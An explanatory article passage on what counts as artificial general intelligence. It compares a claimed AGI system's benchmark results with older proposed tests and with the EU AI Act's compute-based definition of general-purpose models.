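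Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI for decades, thinks the "G" requires more efficient learning. In his view, a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason much better. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on all of Astra's test results and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

### Astra against older proposals

The AGI Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It therefore compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. They include:

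- the Turing test
- the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it
- the Coffee Test, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar home
- the Robot Student Test, in which a machine earns a university degree
- the Employment Test, in which machines qualify for ordinary human jobs
- the ten tasks of the Marcus-Brundage bet.

The proposals have little in common. A system without a body could pass the Turing test but could not make coffee, as another test requires. Results are also missing for many of the proposals. For the first two tests, the society's table gives only "prior GPT evidence", which comes from earlier models. That evidence may well apply to Astra, since newer models are usually better, but the society warns against crediting one system with what another has done.

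The best-documented results are on newer benchmarks. Besides its ARC-AGI-3 scores, Astra got 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. No rule converts these scores into a verdict on AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also reports complaints from outside researchers that some of Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimized prompts.

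### What each claim specifies

Johnson asked of the phrase "smarter than humans": which humans, at what, and using which tools? These are close to the four parts that a claim of generality needs:

| Claim | Tasks | How many | Standard | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Four named tests | All | A pass mark for each | One system; 100 hours of play |
| Metaculus, "general" | Four named tests | All | A pass mark for each | One system |
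| Marcus-Brundage bet | Ten named tasks | Eight | A panel's judgement | By the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Most | Better than humans | None |
| Huang's post | None | None | None | None |

The more completely a claim fills in the table, the easier it is to settle and the less it covers. Nobody can settle Huang's claim. An afternoon of exams and a video game would settle the first Metaculus question, but a pass would not show that the system can do anything else. The charter is in between, since its tasks matter to almost everyone but would be very expensive to test.

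None of the five includes much about novelty. The exceptions are the old limit on SAT exams, which addressed it directly, and the bet's requirement that the films, novels and games be new. A system could meet the rest of the criteria through preparation alone.

### "A wide range of distinct tasks" in EU law

Legislators have to define generality in advance, rather than leave it to a panel of judges or a forecasting site, because companies need to know which rules apply to them. The EU's AI Act puts special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", such as documenting how they trained the model. Article 3 defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, when two tasks are distinct, or what counts as competent.

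In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets this definition. It decided that a precise list of tasks was not possible, because these models have so many abilities and uses. Instead, it chose a stand-in with two parts. A model presumptively counts as general-purpose if:

- its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic; and
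- it can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

The Commission says this is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, so a billion-parameter model would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens (10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹)).

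This is a far lower bar than AGI. It includes many models that could not pass the Metaculus tests and does not compare them with people. The purpose is also different, since the Act is meant to cover models that other companies will build into many kinds of products.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show what the model can do. DeepMind trained its Gato network on 604 tasks. Based on the network's size and the amount of training data, this took roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations, about a twenty-fifth of the threshold. If computing power were the only test, Gato would not count as general-purpose.

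Under the guidelines, a model below the compute threshold can still count if it is general enough, and a model above it can be too narrow to count. The Commission gives three examples of models that would not count despite passing the compute threshold. A model built to play chess or video games and one built to model the weather don't produce the right type of output. A speech transcription model meets both the compute and output requirements, because it generates text, but the Commission excludes it because it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

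For that model, the stand-in gives the wrong answer, so officials have to return to the Act's wording and decide what counts as a distinct task. By the Commission's reasoning, a program that transcribes 100 languages would probably still be doing one task, even if a company described it as doing 100.
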